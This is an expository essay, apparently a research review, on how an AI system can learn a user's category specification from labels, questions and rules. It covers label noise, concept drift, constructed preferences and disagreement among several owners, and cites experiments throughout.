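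Adding explanations to the prompt made no difference, and adding the questions and answers gained two points, or six emails out of 300. The large improvement, 40 emails, came when the model condensed everything into new descriptions. Hancock and colleagues' explanations were likewise useful because the system turned them into rules. An explanation left in a long record of examples may help very little, at least with models from 2023.

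However, the study had no version that rewrote the descriptions from labels alone, so the questions may have contributed most of the improvement or almost none of it. They also added work, since each participant answered 30 questions to go with ten labels, and one called the process tedious. Participants labelled the test emails after building the classifier, so the questions may have influenced those labels too. Bohra and colleagues built the system for a software company that now sells it, and recruited participants through direct connections.

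Longer descriptions worked less well when the team used the system to sort academic abstracts by topic. Descriptions written by GPT-3.5 led to 74.8% accuracy, compared with 63.2% for those written by the stronger GPT-4, which were longer and followed the training examples too closely.

### Choosing between descriptions of behaviour

The most recent challenge to labelling comes from research on writing programs. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that people make too many mistakes when they label complicated inputs, and that multiple-choice questions about the program's behaviour are easier to answer correctly.

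Suppose Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own, and gives one edited photo as an example. She is the only person smiling in it, so a program that blurs everyone who isn't smiling would produce the same result. A labelling system might next show her a crowded photo and ask her to mark every face correctly. The new system, Socrates, works as follows:

1. It looks for a situation in which as many pairs of candidate programs as possible would behave differently. The situation must also be simple to describe, such as a photo of Alice with two other people who differ in expression and hair colour.
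2. It works out what each program would do and groups the programs that would do the same thing.
3. It merges the groups into at most four answers of similar size, so that any choice rules out a large share of the programs.
4. A language model puts the question into plain words, for example by asking which people should remain unblurred.

If a question's four possible answers divide the candidate interpretations into equal groups, any answer eliminates three quarters of them, while a yes-or-no label that splits them evenly eliminates half. Narrowing the shopper's sixteen interpretations to one would therefore take two such questions instead of four labels. The first question could ask whether to include jackets and van accessories, only jackets, only van accessories, or neither.

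Eighteen computer science students answered both kinds of query. They had read a description of what each program was supposed to do, so every query had a correct answer.

| Type of program | Correct, multiple choice | Correct, labelling | Seconds, multiple choice | Seconds, labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging tables | 93.8% | 86.7% | 60.5 | 98.8 |
| Restructuring nested data | 77.8% | 54.1% | 59.9 | 70.5 |
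| Editing photos | 88.2% | 57.9% | 45.5 | 38.6 |
| Searching for photos | 92.3% | 57.8% | 25.6 | 21.2 |
| Overall | 88.5% | 64.1% | 48.2 | 55.9 |

The overall difference in accuracy was highly significant. Time differed significantly only for tables, where labelling meant typing out the whole result.

This is weaker evidence against labels for a classifier. With photos, people made mistakes because they overlooked or misidentified objects, and a short listing for a jacket has much less to overlook. The students were also working out what someone else's program should do, not what they wanted themselves. The shopper's verdict on an offer is what the classifier is supposed to match, unless they misread the listing.

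If labels are unreliable, multiple choice has a large advantage. A question with four equally likely answers, answered correctly 88.5% of the time with the mistakes spread evenly, gives 1.3 bits of information, while even a perfect yes-or-no label gives at most 1 bit.

Barnaby and colleagues also argue that labelling systems can request labels only for the items they have, which applies to the shopper more directly than their first argument. In tests on 157 tasks with a simulated user who never made mistakes, Socrates always found the intended program. The labelling systems found it in 76% to 86% of tasks. They missed it in the rest mainly because they stopped once the remaining programs agreed on a fixed set of inputs, even though some of those programs behaved differently on new inputs. Similarly, if no shop is selling van accessories this week, no label from the pool can settle whether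 they count, but a question or a generated boundary case can.

The method would be difficult to apply to specifications written in plain language. Socrates can calculate exactly where two programs differ because they are written in a formal language. A system that compares two readings of "camping equipment" has to apply both readings to items or use a language model to predict where they might differ.

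### Matching the format to the gap

A question or a rule is usually better than a label when the shopper knows about a distinction but hasn't written it down. They already know they don't want rain jackets, so asking "Does clothing count?" gets the answer and also covers boots and gloves. If the category turns out too broad, a label on the down slippers can correct it later. A multiple-choice question suits distinctions with more than two sensible answers, such as whether to include all power stations, only portable ones or none.

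When the shopper has never thought of a case, asking them to write more rules won't help, and an open question such as "What else should I leave out?" probably won't either, so the assistant has to raise the case itself. Showing the shopper a real play tent works well, because they can see its price, size and picture. Once they have labelled it, the assistant can ask for their reason to learn how far to extend the label to other products.

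If the model has misread a clear rule, asking the shopper a question only makes them repeat the rule. A label is more useful because it can be used to test the reworded rule.

A shopper with no settled view will find labelling easiest, because they can react to one power station at a time without committing to a general rule. Answering a yes-or-no question would push them to make up a rule, which the assistant might then apply to hundreds of offers.

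The assistant usually can't tell in advance which of these causes applies, but the shopper's answer can reveal it. The assistant could show one offer, ask for a label, and list two or three possible reasons along with "something else", "I already told you this" and "not sure". Choosing a reason supplies the missing rule, "I already told you this" suggests a misreading, and "not sure" means the assistant shouldn't write a rule yet. None of these experiments tested that combination. It would take longer than a plain label, so it makes most sense for offers where the reason affects many others.

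## What if the user's own judgement is unsettled?

A "not sure" button only helps if people press it, and many will give an answer even without a view. An "in" from a shopper who hesitated looks the same as one from a shopper who was certain. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, raise this problem for the human ratings that companies use to train chatbots, and trace it through sixty years of research. In a classic 1964 study of public opinion, people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave answers that were barely related. Some apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

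### Why borderline items draw unreliable labels

People are less consistent when a choice is close. In a retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, then judged the same pairs three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time (34 of 46) when they had first called it "much better", but only 58.6% of the time (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the gap could be due to chance. A switch to "about the same" also counted as a change, so some of the changes were small.

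*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports a similar pattern in scores for how subjective a text is. The more two annotators had disagreed about a text, the more each changed their own score when they scored it again. Part of this is a statistical effect, because a large gap often means that one score was unusually extreme, and a second attempt tends to be closer to the middle.

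In *Active Classification with Uncertainty Comparison Queries*, Cui and Sato (2020) asked people how hard they found two kinds of question about handwritten Japanese characters. The characters were all either "na" or "wo", which look alike in cursive script. One kind of question asked which character an image showed. The other, called an uncertainty comparison, showed two images and asked which was easier to read. In one study, 50 annotators rated how hard the comparison was relative to naming the characters, on a scale where 3 meant equally hard and lower numbers meant the comparison was easier. The average was 2.57 for two easy images and 2.84 for two hard ones, and only the average for easy images was significantly different from 3.

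The contrast was sharper when the annotators' own answers determined which pairs came next. On a separate measure of difficulty, pairs with at least one easy image scored 0.16 or 0.17, and pairs with two hard images scored 0.56. One annotator said of unreadable pairs, "I tend to choose them at random". A handwritten character has a correct answer, which a matter of taste may lack. Cui and Sato also measured how difficult the questions seemed rather than how often the answers were wrong, but someone who picks at random will not give reliable answers.

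The most informative item can therefore get the noisiest label. Suppose the shopper has no firm view on power stations, so a label for one is only 60% reliable. The sixteen interpretations split evenly over it, but at that reliability the label is worth just 0.03 bits. The shopper wants a driving jacket made for camper-van trips only if both clothing and van accessories count. Only four interpretations accept the jacket, but the shopper has firm views on both points, so its label is 95% reliable and worth 0.56 bits. A system choosing by information gain would ask about the jacket first if it had accurate estimates of each label's reliability. If it assumed 95% for every label, it would value the power station at 0.71 bits and ask about that first.

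An item can be ambiguous under the specification but easy for the specification's author to label. The shopper knows whether rain jackets count, even though the sentence they wrote leaves it unclear. The best items to ask about are those that the interpretations label differently and the author can label without hesitation. For power stations, the assistant could start with the pocket-sized battery and the unit that can run a house, and leave the toolbox-sized one until later.

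Cui and Sato's algorithm goes further by not requiring anyone to label the hardest items. It uses uncertainty comparisons to collect a small set of them, at most 35 in the experiments, and gives those random labels. It then classifies every other item by whether it looks more like a "na" than the items in that set do. Similarly, the shopper could say which offers are more clearly camping gear than the toolbox-sized battery without deciding whether the battery is camping gear.

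### Categories that change during labelling

Some labels change because the person's standard has changed, rather than through carelessness. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues introduced the term "concept evolution" for the way a person's idea of a category shifts as they label, in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (2014). In one of their experiments, nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart (reported by Amershi in *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, 2016). On average, each expert gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times and changed about 37 labels.

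Careless mistakes should go in both directions about equally. With 37 changes between two labels, a test of symmetry would be significant at the 5% level only if at least 25 went in the same direction. Six of the nine experts had a significant imbalance, so most of them seem to have shifted their standard.

Not everyone's labels shift like this. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether contrasts such as "rather than" in research papers were annoying. On 80 hidden repeats, one annotator kept 61 labels and the other kept 67, which is close to the experts' consistency. But the first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, which looks like ordinary noise. The second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels on recent papers rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days, but was flat within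 each batch. An annotator's standard may therefore change between sessions even if it seems steady during each one.

Inconsistency also limits how accurate a classifier can appear. A classifier that perfectly reproduced an average expert's first set of labels would score only 81.7% against that expert's second set.

Kulesza and colleagues' remedy is structured labelling, in which people sort items into groups within "in" and "out". Someone labelling pages about cats might create groups for lions, cat posters and blogs, give each a short name, and later move, merge or split them. An assisted version recommends a group for each new item and shows similar items. The shopper could group toolbox-sized power stations under "in", then move the whole group to "out" if they decide against them.

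People revised their labels more with structured labelling than with the traditional method, and their labels were more consistent. Both differences were statistically significant, and people preferred structured labelling. However, the groups remind people of their earlier decisions, so their labels may have been more consistent partly because they followed those decisions, including bad ones.

### Criteria that shift during grading

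The same thing happens when people grade a language model's output. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduces EvalGen, a tool that helps developers create automatic checks. A language model suggests criteria, the developer marks outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those grades. Nine practitioners used it for up to 40 minutes on a task that involved finding the names of well-known people, companies and other entities in 100 tweets.

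Shankar and colleagues saw two kinds of "criteria drift". Participants wanted to add criteria when they met a new type of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Several participants went back to change earlier grades, and one said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it".

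One participant twice marked an output as bad without believing it was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Those grades would count as reliable in a retest, even though they misrepresent what the participant thought. Structured labelling carries the same risk.

The study shows that criteria can shift within a single session, but not how often they do in ordinary use. Participants were mostly grading someone else's task, and Shankar and colleagues did not count the changed grades or check whether the new criteria lasted. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), a later study of how people describe attempts at social influence, had annotators repeat part of their work after gaining experience. More than half of their new descriptions were more detailed. They also changed 335 consequences from definite to possible, and only 74 from possible to definite. That shift may reflect growing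 competence, as the paper suggests, or a habit of writing more cautiously.

### Did the question reveal the preference or create it?

Suppose the shopper accepts a power station in March and rejects one in April. They may have discovered a preference they already held, such as wanting to get away from electrical devices when camping. Or they may have had no preference until the assistant asked, and formed one from whatever came to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues call the second a constructed preference, and cite research in which people chose differently depending on whether they read of a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate".

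They list four signs of a genuine preference: it is stable over time, survives rewording, predicts what people do and fits their related attitudes. For the shopper, the evidence could look like this:

| Evidence | If the preference already existed | If the question created it |
|---|---|---|
| What the shopper bought before the question | Fits the new label | Shows no clear pattern |
| A label for the same offer weeks later | Stays the same | May change |
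| "Should I hide this?" instead of "Should I show this?" | Same verdict | Verdict may change |
| Different offers shown beforehand | Same verdict | Verdict may depend on those offers |
| Labels for similar offers | Fit together | May conflict |

A stable label doesn't show that the shopper had the preference before the question, because a preference formed while answering can last, especially if the shopper remembers the earlier answer. The shopper's explanation doesn't show this either, because people can give reasons for choices they never made. Earlier purchases are better evidence, since the question cannot have influenced them.

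Varying the earlier offers is also a good test, but it requires a group of people. Researchers could show half of them small batteries and the other half large generators, then ask everyone to label the same toolbox-sized power station. If 50% of one group and 70% of the other would accept it, the experiment would need about 90 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The classifier should follow the shopper's current view in both cases, but the earlier "in" label was a mistake only if the shopper has discovered that they never wanted power stations. If the question created the preference, the label was a fair record of a passing view, and a different question might have led to a different specification. The student who decided during the Promptimizer study that some earlier labels had been wrong could have been in either position.

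When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing annotators at random would also overturn some narrow majorities, so inconsistency may not explain every change.

### Stated priorities and actual ratings

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, October 2026) suggests that general priorities are a poor guide to the details, although an author could avoid the noise of individual labels by stating them. The study analysed 1,396 people who first rated how important seven qualities of a chatbot's answers were to them, such as being factual or creative, and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100.

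Length had the strongest association with the ratings, although it was never mentioned in the survey. Among responses to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher.

Whether people's priorities matched their ratings depended on how Chen and colleagues measured the qualities. One measure used features of the text, such as the number of numerals and capitalised words as a sign of factual content. By that measure, people who gave a quality higher priority barely rewarded it more, with an average difference of 0.09 points (95% interval −0.08 to 0.25). The other measure used other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the response. People who valued factual answers gave higher ratings to models that others had found factual, and the average difference across the seven qualities was 0.93 points. Counting capital letters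 is a crude way to measure how factual an answer is, so the weak result for text features doesn't prove that people lack insight into their own preferences.

Specific requests were more informative about specific features. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. Even so, personal information hardly helped predict which of two responses someone would rate higher. A general model with no information about the person was right for 65.8% of pairs.

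| Change to the general model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Add stated priorities, combined with text features | −0.23 |
| Add specific requests and comments from other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add demographics and experience with language models | −0.55 |
| Use a more flexible general model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

These people had a median of only six conversations each, with chatbots from 2023, so longer histories may be more useful. Rating a chatbot's answer also differs from sorting offers. For the shopper, the study's results support using concrete statements such as "nothing heavier than 5 kg" rather than abstract ones such as "I care about practicality", which could justify accepting or rejecting almost any power station.

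### How the system can influence the answer

If people form preferences while they label, the system's choices may affect what they decide. The most obvious risk is showing them the model's verdict. Microsoft's *Rubric refinement workflow* is a guide to grading an AI agent's answers from 1 to 5 and revising the grading criteria. It recommends a view that hides the AI's grade and reasoning until the person has graded the answer, because seeing them can bias their judgement. A second view then shows both grades so they can look for patterns in the disagreements.

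In Agile Deliberation, seeing the classifier's verdict beside each image made mistakes easy to correct, but it may also have led unsure users to agree with it. A system can keep the user's first label independent and still make mistakes easy to correct by recording that label before showing the verdict, then letting the user change it. If users change their labels towards the verdict much more often than away from it, the verdict is influencing them. Some of those changes will correct real mistakes, so users should give a reason for each one.

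The order of items may also affect the user's judgement, though the effect isn't always large. A £300 power station could seem extravagant after a row of £8 mugs and reasonable after a £2,000 generator. In the data that Chen and colleagues analysed, the survey listed the qualities in random order, and a quality's position shifted its importance rating by at most 1.4 points out of 100. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) likewise found no bias towards the first or second of two responses. A system should still shuffle the items, because doing so takes almost no effort.

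The choice of items can change how much people appear to disagree. The 2026 experiments in *When Agents Steer Human Perception* used generated pictures that blended two animals, such as a bird and a cat, with 36 pairs of animals and 20 participants for each pair. The team trained models to imitate individual participants, then selected pictures on which two people's models gave different answers. The two people disagreed on about 50% of these pictures, compared with 34.6% of random pictures. About 78% of the disagreements apparently went in the direction the models had predicted, compared with 50% for random pictures. A second round with new pictures, about two hours later, gave similar results, but it involved few people and pairs of animals.

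The models may have produced these results by finding pictures that two people already saw differently, without anyone changing their mind. Even then, anyone who looked only at the selected pictures would overestimate how often the two people disagree. A system that selects ambiguous examples also makes disagreement look more common than it is, which matters most when several people share a specification.

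### Specifications with several owners

Suppose the shopper shares the assistant with a partner who has just bought a camper van. The shopper rejects the swivel base and the partner accepts it. If the system pools their labels, the answers about van accessories look random, and it may keep asking about them. More labels won't help, because both people have already given clear answers.

Repeated labels can distinguish a real split from indecision. The table shows how often two labels for the same item would match, assuming mistakes are independent.

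| Situation | Same person, asked twice | Two different owners |
|---|---|---|
| Both want the item, and their labels are 95% reliable | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| One wants it and the other doesn't, and their labels are 95% reliable | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Neither has a view, and both pick at random | 50% | 50% |

A clear split may mean that the owners want different things or that they understand a word differently. Two of Shankar and colleagues' participants each had a rule against hashtags. One didn't want the company name to appear at all if the tweet contained "#Nike", while the other wanted "Nike" without the symbol. The tool gave both of them a check for the symbol, which suited only the second person. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017), in *Revolt*, point out that screening out careless workers doesn't solve this, because conscientious people can read an incomplete guideline differently. Consistency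 checks miss it too, since each person may apply their own reading consistently.

To find the cause, the system can write out both readings and ask each owner to label the item under each one. If their labels now match, the wording was unclear, and the owners only have to choose a reading, though they may still disagree about which. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) gives an example from two databases of political events. One counts a demonstration if at least three people take part, while the other requires 50. Three language models accepted the same text under the first definition and rejected it under the second. Each verdict was correct under its definition, so more labels could not show which definition to use.

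Some differences in labels between definitions come from model errors instead. In the same study, every text that met a stricter definition of terrorism should also have met a broader one. But of the texts about assassinations that the models accepted under the stricter definition, they accepted only 90.4% to 95.5% under the broader one. The owners should rule out errors like these before they negotiate.

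Discussion can help even if it doesn't produce agreement. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) describes annotators identifying language hostile to autistic people. Guidelines and examples did not account for the annotators' different perspectives, but group discussions helped them understand how the others approached the task.

If the split remains, someone has to decide how to handle it, because it can't be resolved from the labels alone. The couple could each have their own specification, or share one that accepts whatever either of them wants, though each would then get a few unwanted offers. A content moderation team may need a single verdict, so it has to decide who rules on such cases and whether removing a harmless post is worse than leaving a harmful one. The owners should also check how much of the catalogue is affected, because even frequent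 disagreement about ambiguous examples may affect few offers.

### Keeping labels that may change

The simplest way to measure unsettled judgement is to have people label some items twice without telling them. Researchers rarely do this. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research, in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers reported whether annotators agreed with themselves over time. A shopper won't tolerate many repeats, but the assistant can save them for labels that would affect many offers. If the second label differs from the first, the assistant should treat the question as open instead of keeping the latest answer.

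An "undecided" option keeps guesses out of the specification. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the distribution of answers to a survey can shift dramatically when it gives people an "I don't know" option. But people may use the option to avoid effort on the items that need a decision. The assistant can also watch for hesitation. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, people who went back and forth between two responses at least twice disagreed with each other more often. For undecided offers, the specification needs a provisional default, such as "show power stations for now", that the assistant marks as unconfirmed.

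Recording a reason with each label makes later changes easier to understand. Microsoft's guide requires reasons and warns against vague ones such as "Pretty good". If the shopper wrote "too heavy to carry" in March, then buys a van and accepts the same power station in April, the recorded reason explains the change. The assistant should treat a reason as a record of what the shopper was thinking about, which may not be what caused the choice. Chen and colleagues found that people's reasons closely matched the qualities they perceived in a response, but had little relation to measurable features such as length.

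After the specification changes, some old labels will be out of date. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) proposes finding the items that the change could affect and automatically relabelling those for which the new definition gives a definite answer. A person reviews a selection of the rest. If the shopper adds "no power stations over 5 kg", the assistant can relabel every listing that gives a weight and ask the shopper about a few that don't.

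This shortcut is unsuitable for the held-out test set, because a rule will always match labels it produced. The shopper should personally relabel the affected test items, along with some that the change didn't affect, without seeing the old labels or the model's output.

Those unaffected items show whether the shopper's general standard has moved as well. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) used a similar check. Researchers rated ideas from an AI system in two rounds, along with the same control ideas both times, and the team subtracted any change in the control ratings from the ratings of the new AI ideas. If the shopper accepts more of the unchanged offers than before, a higher score for the classifier may be partly due to the shopper becoming more lenient.
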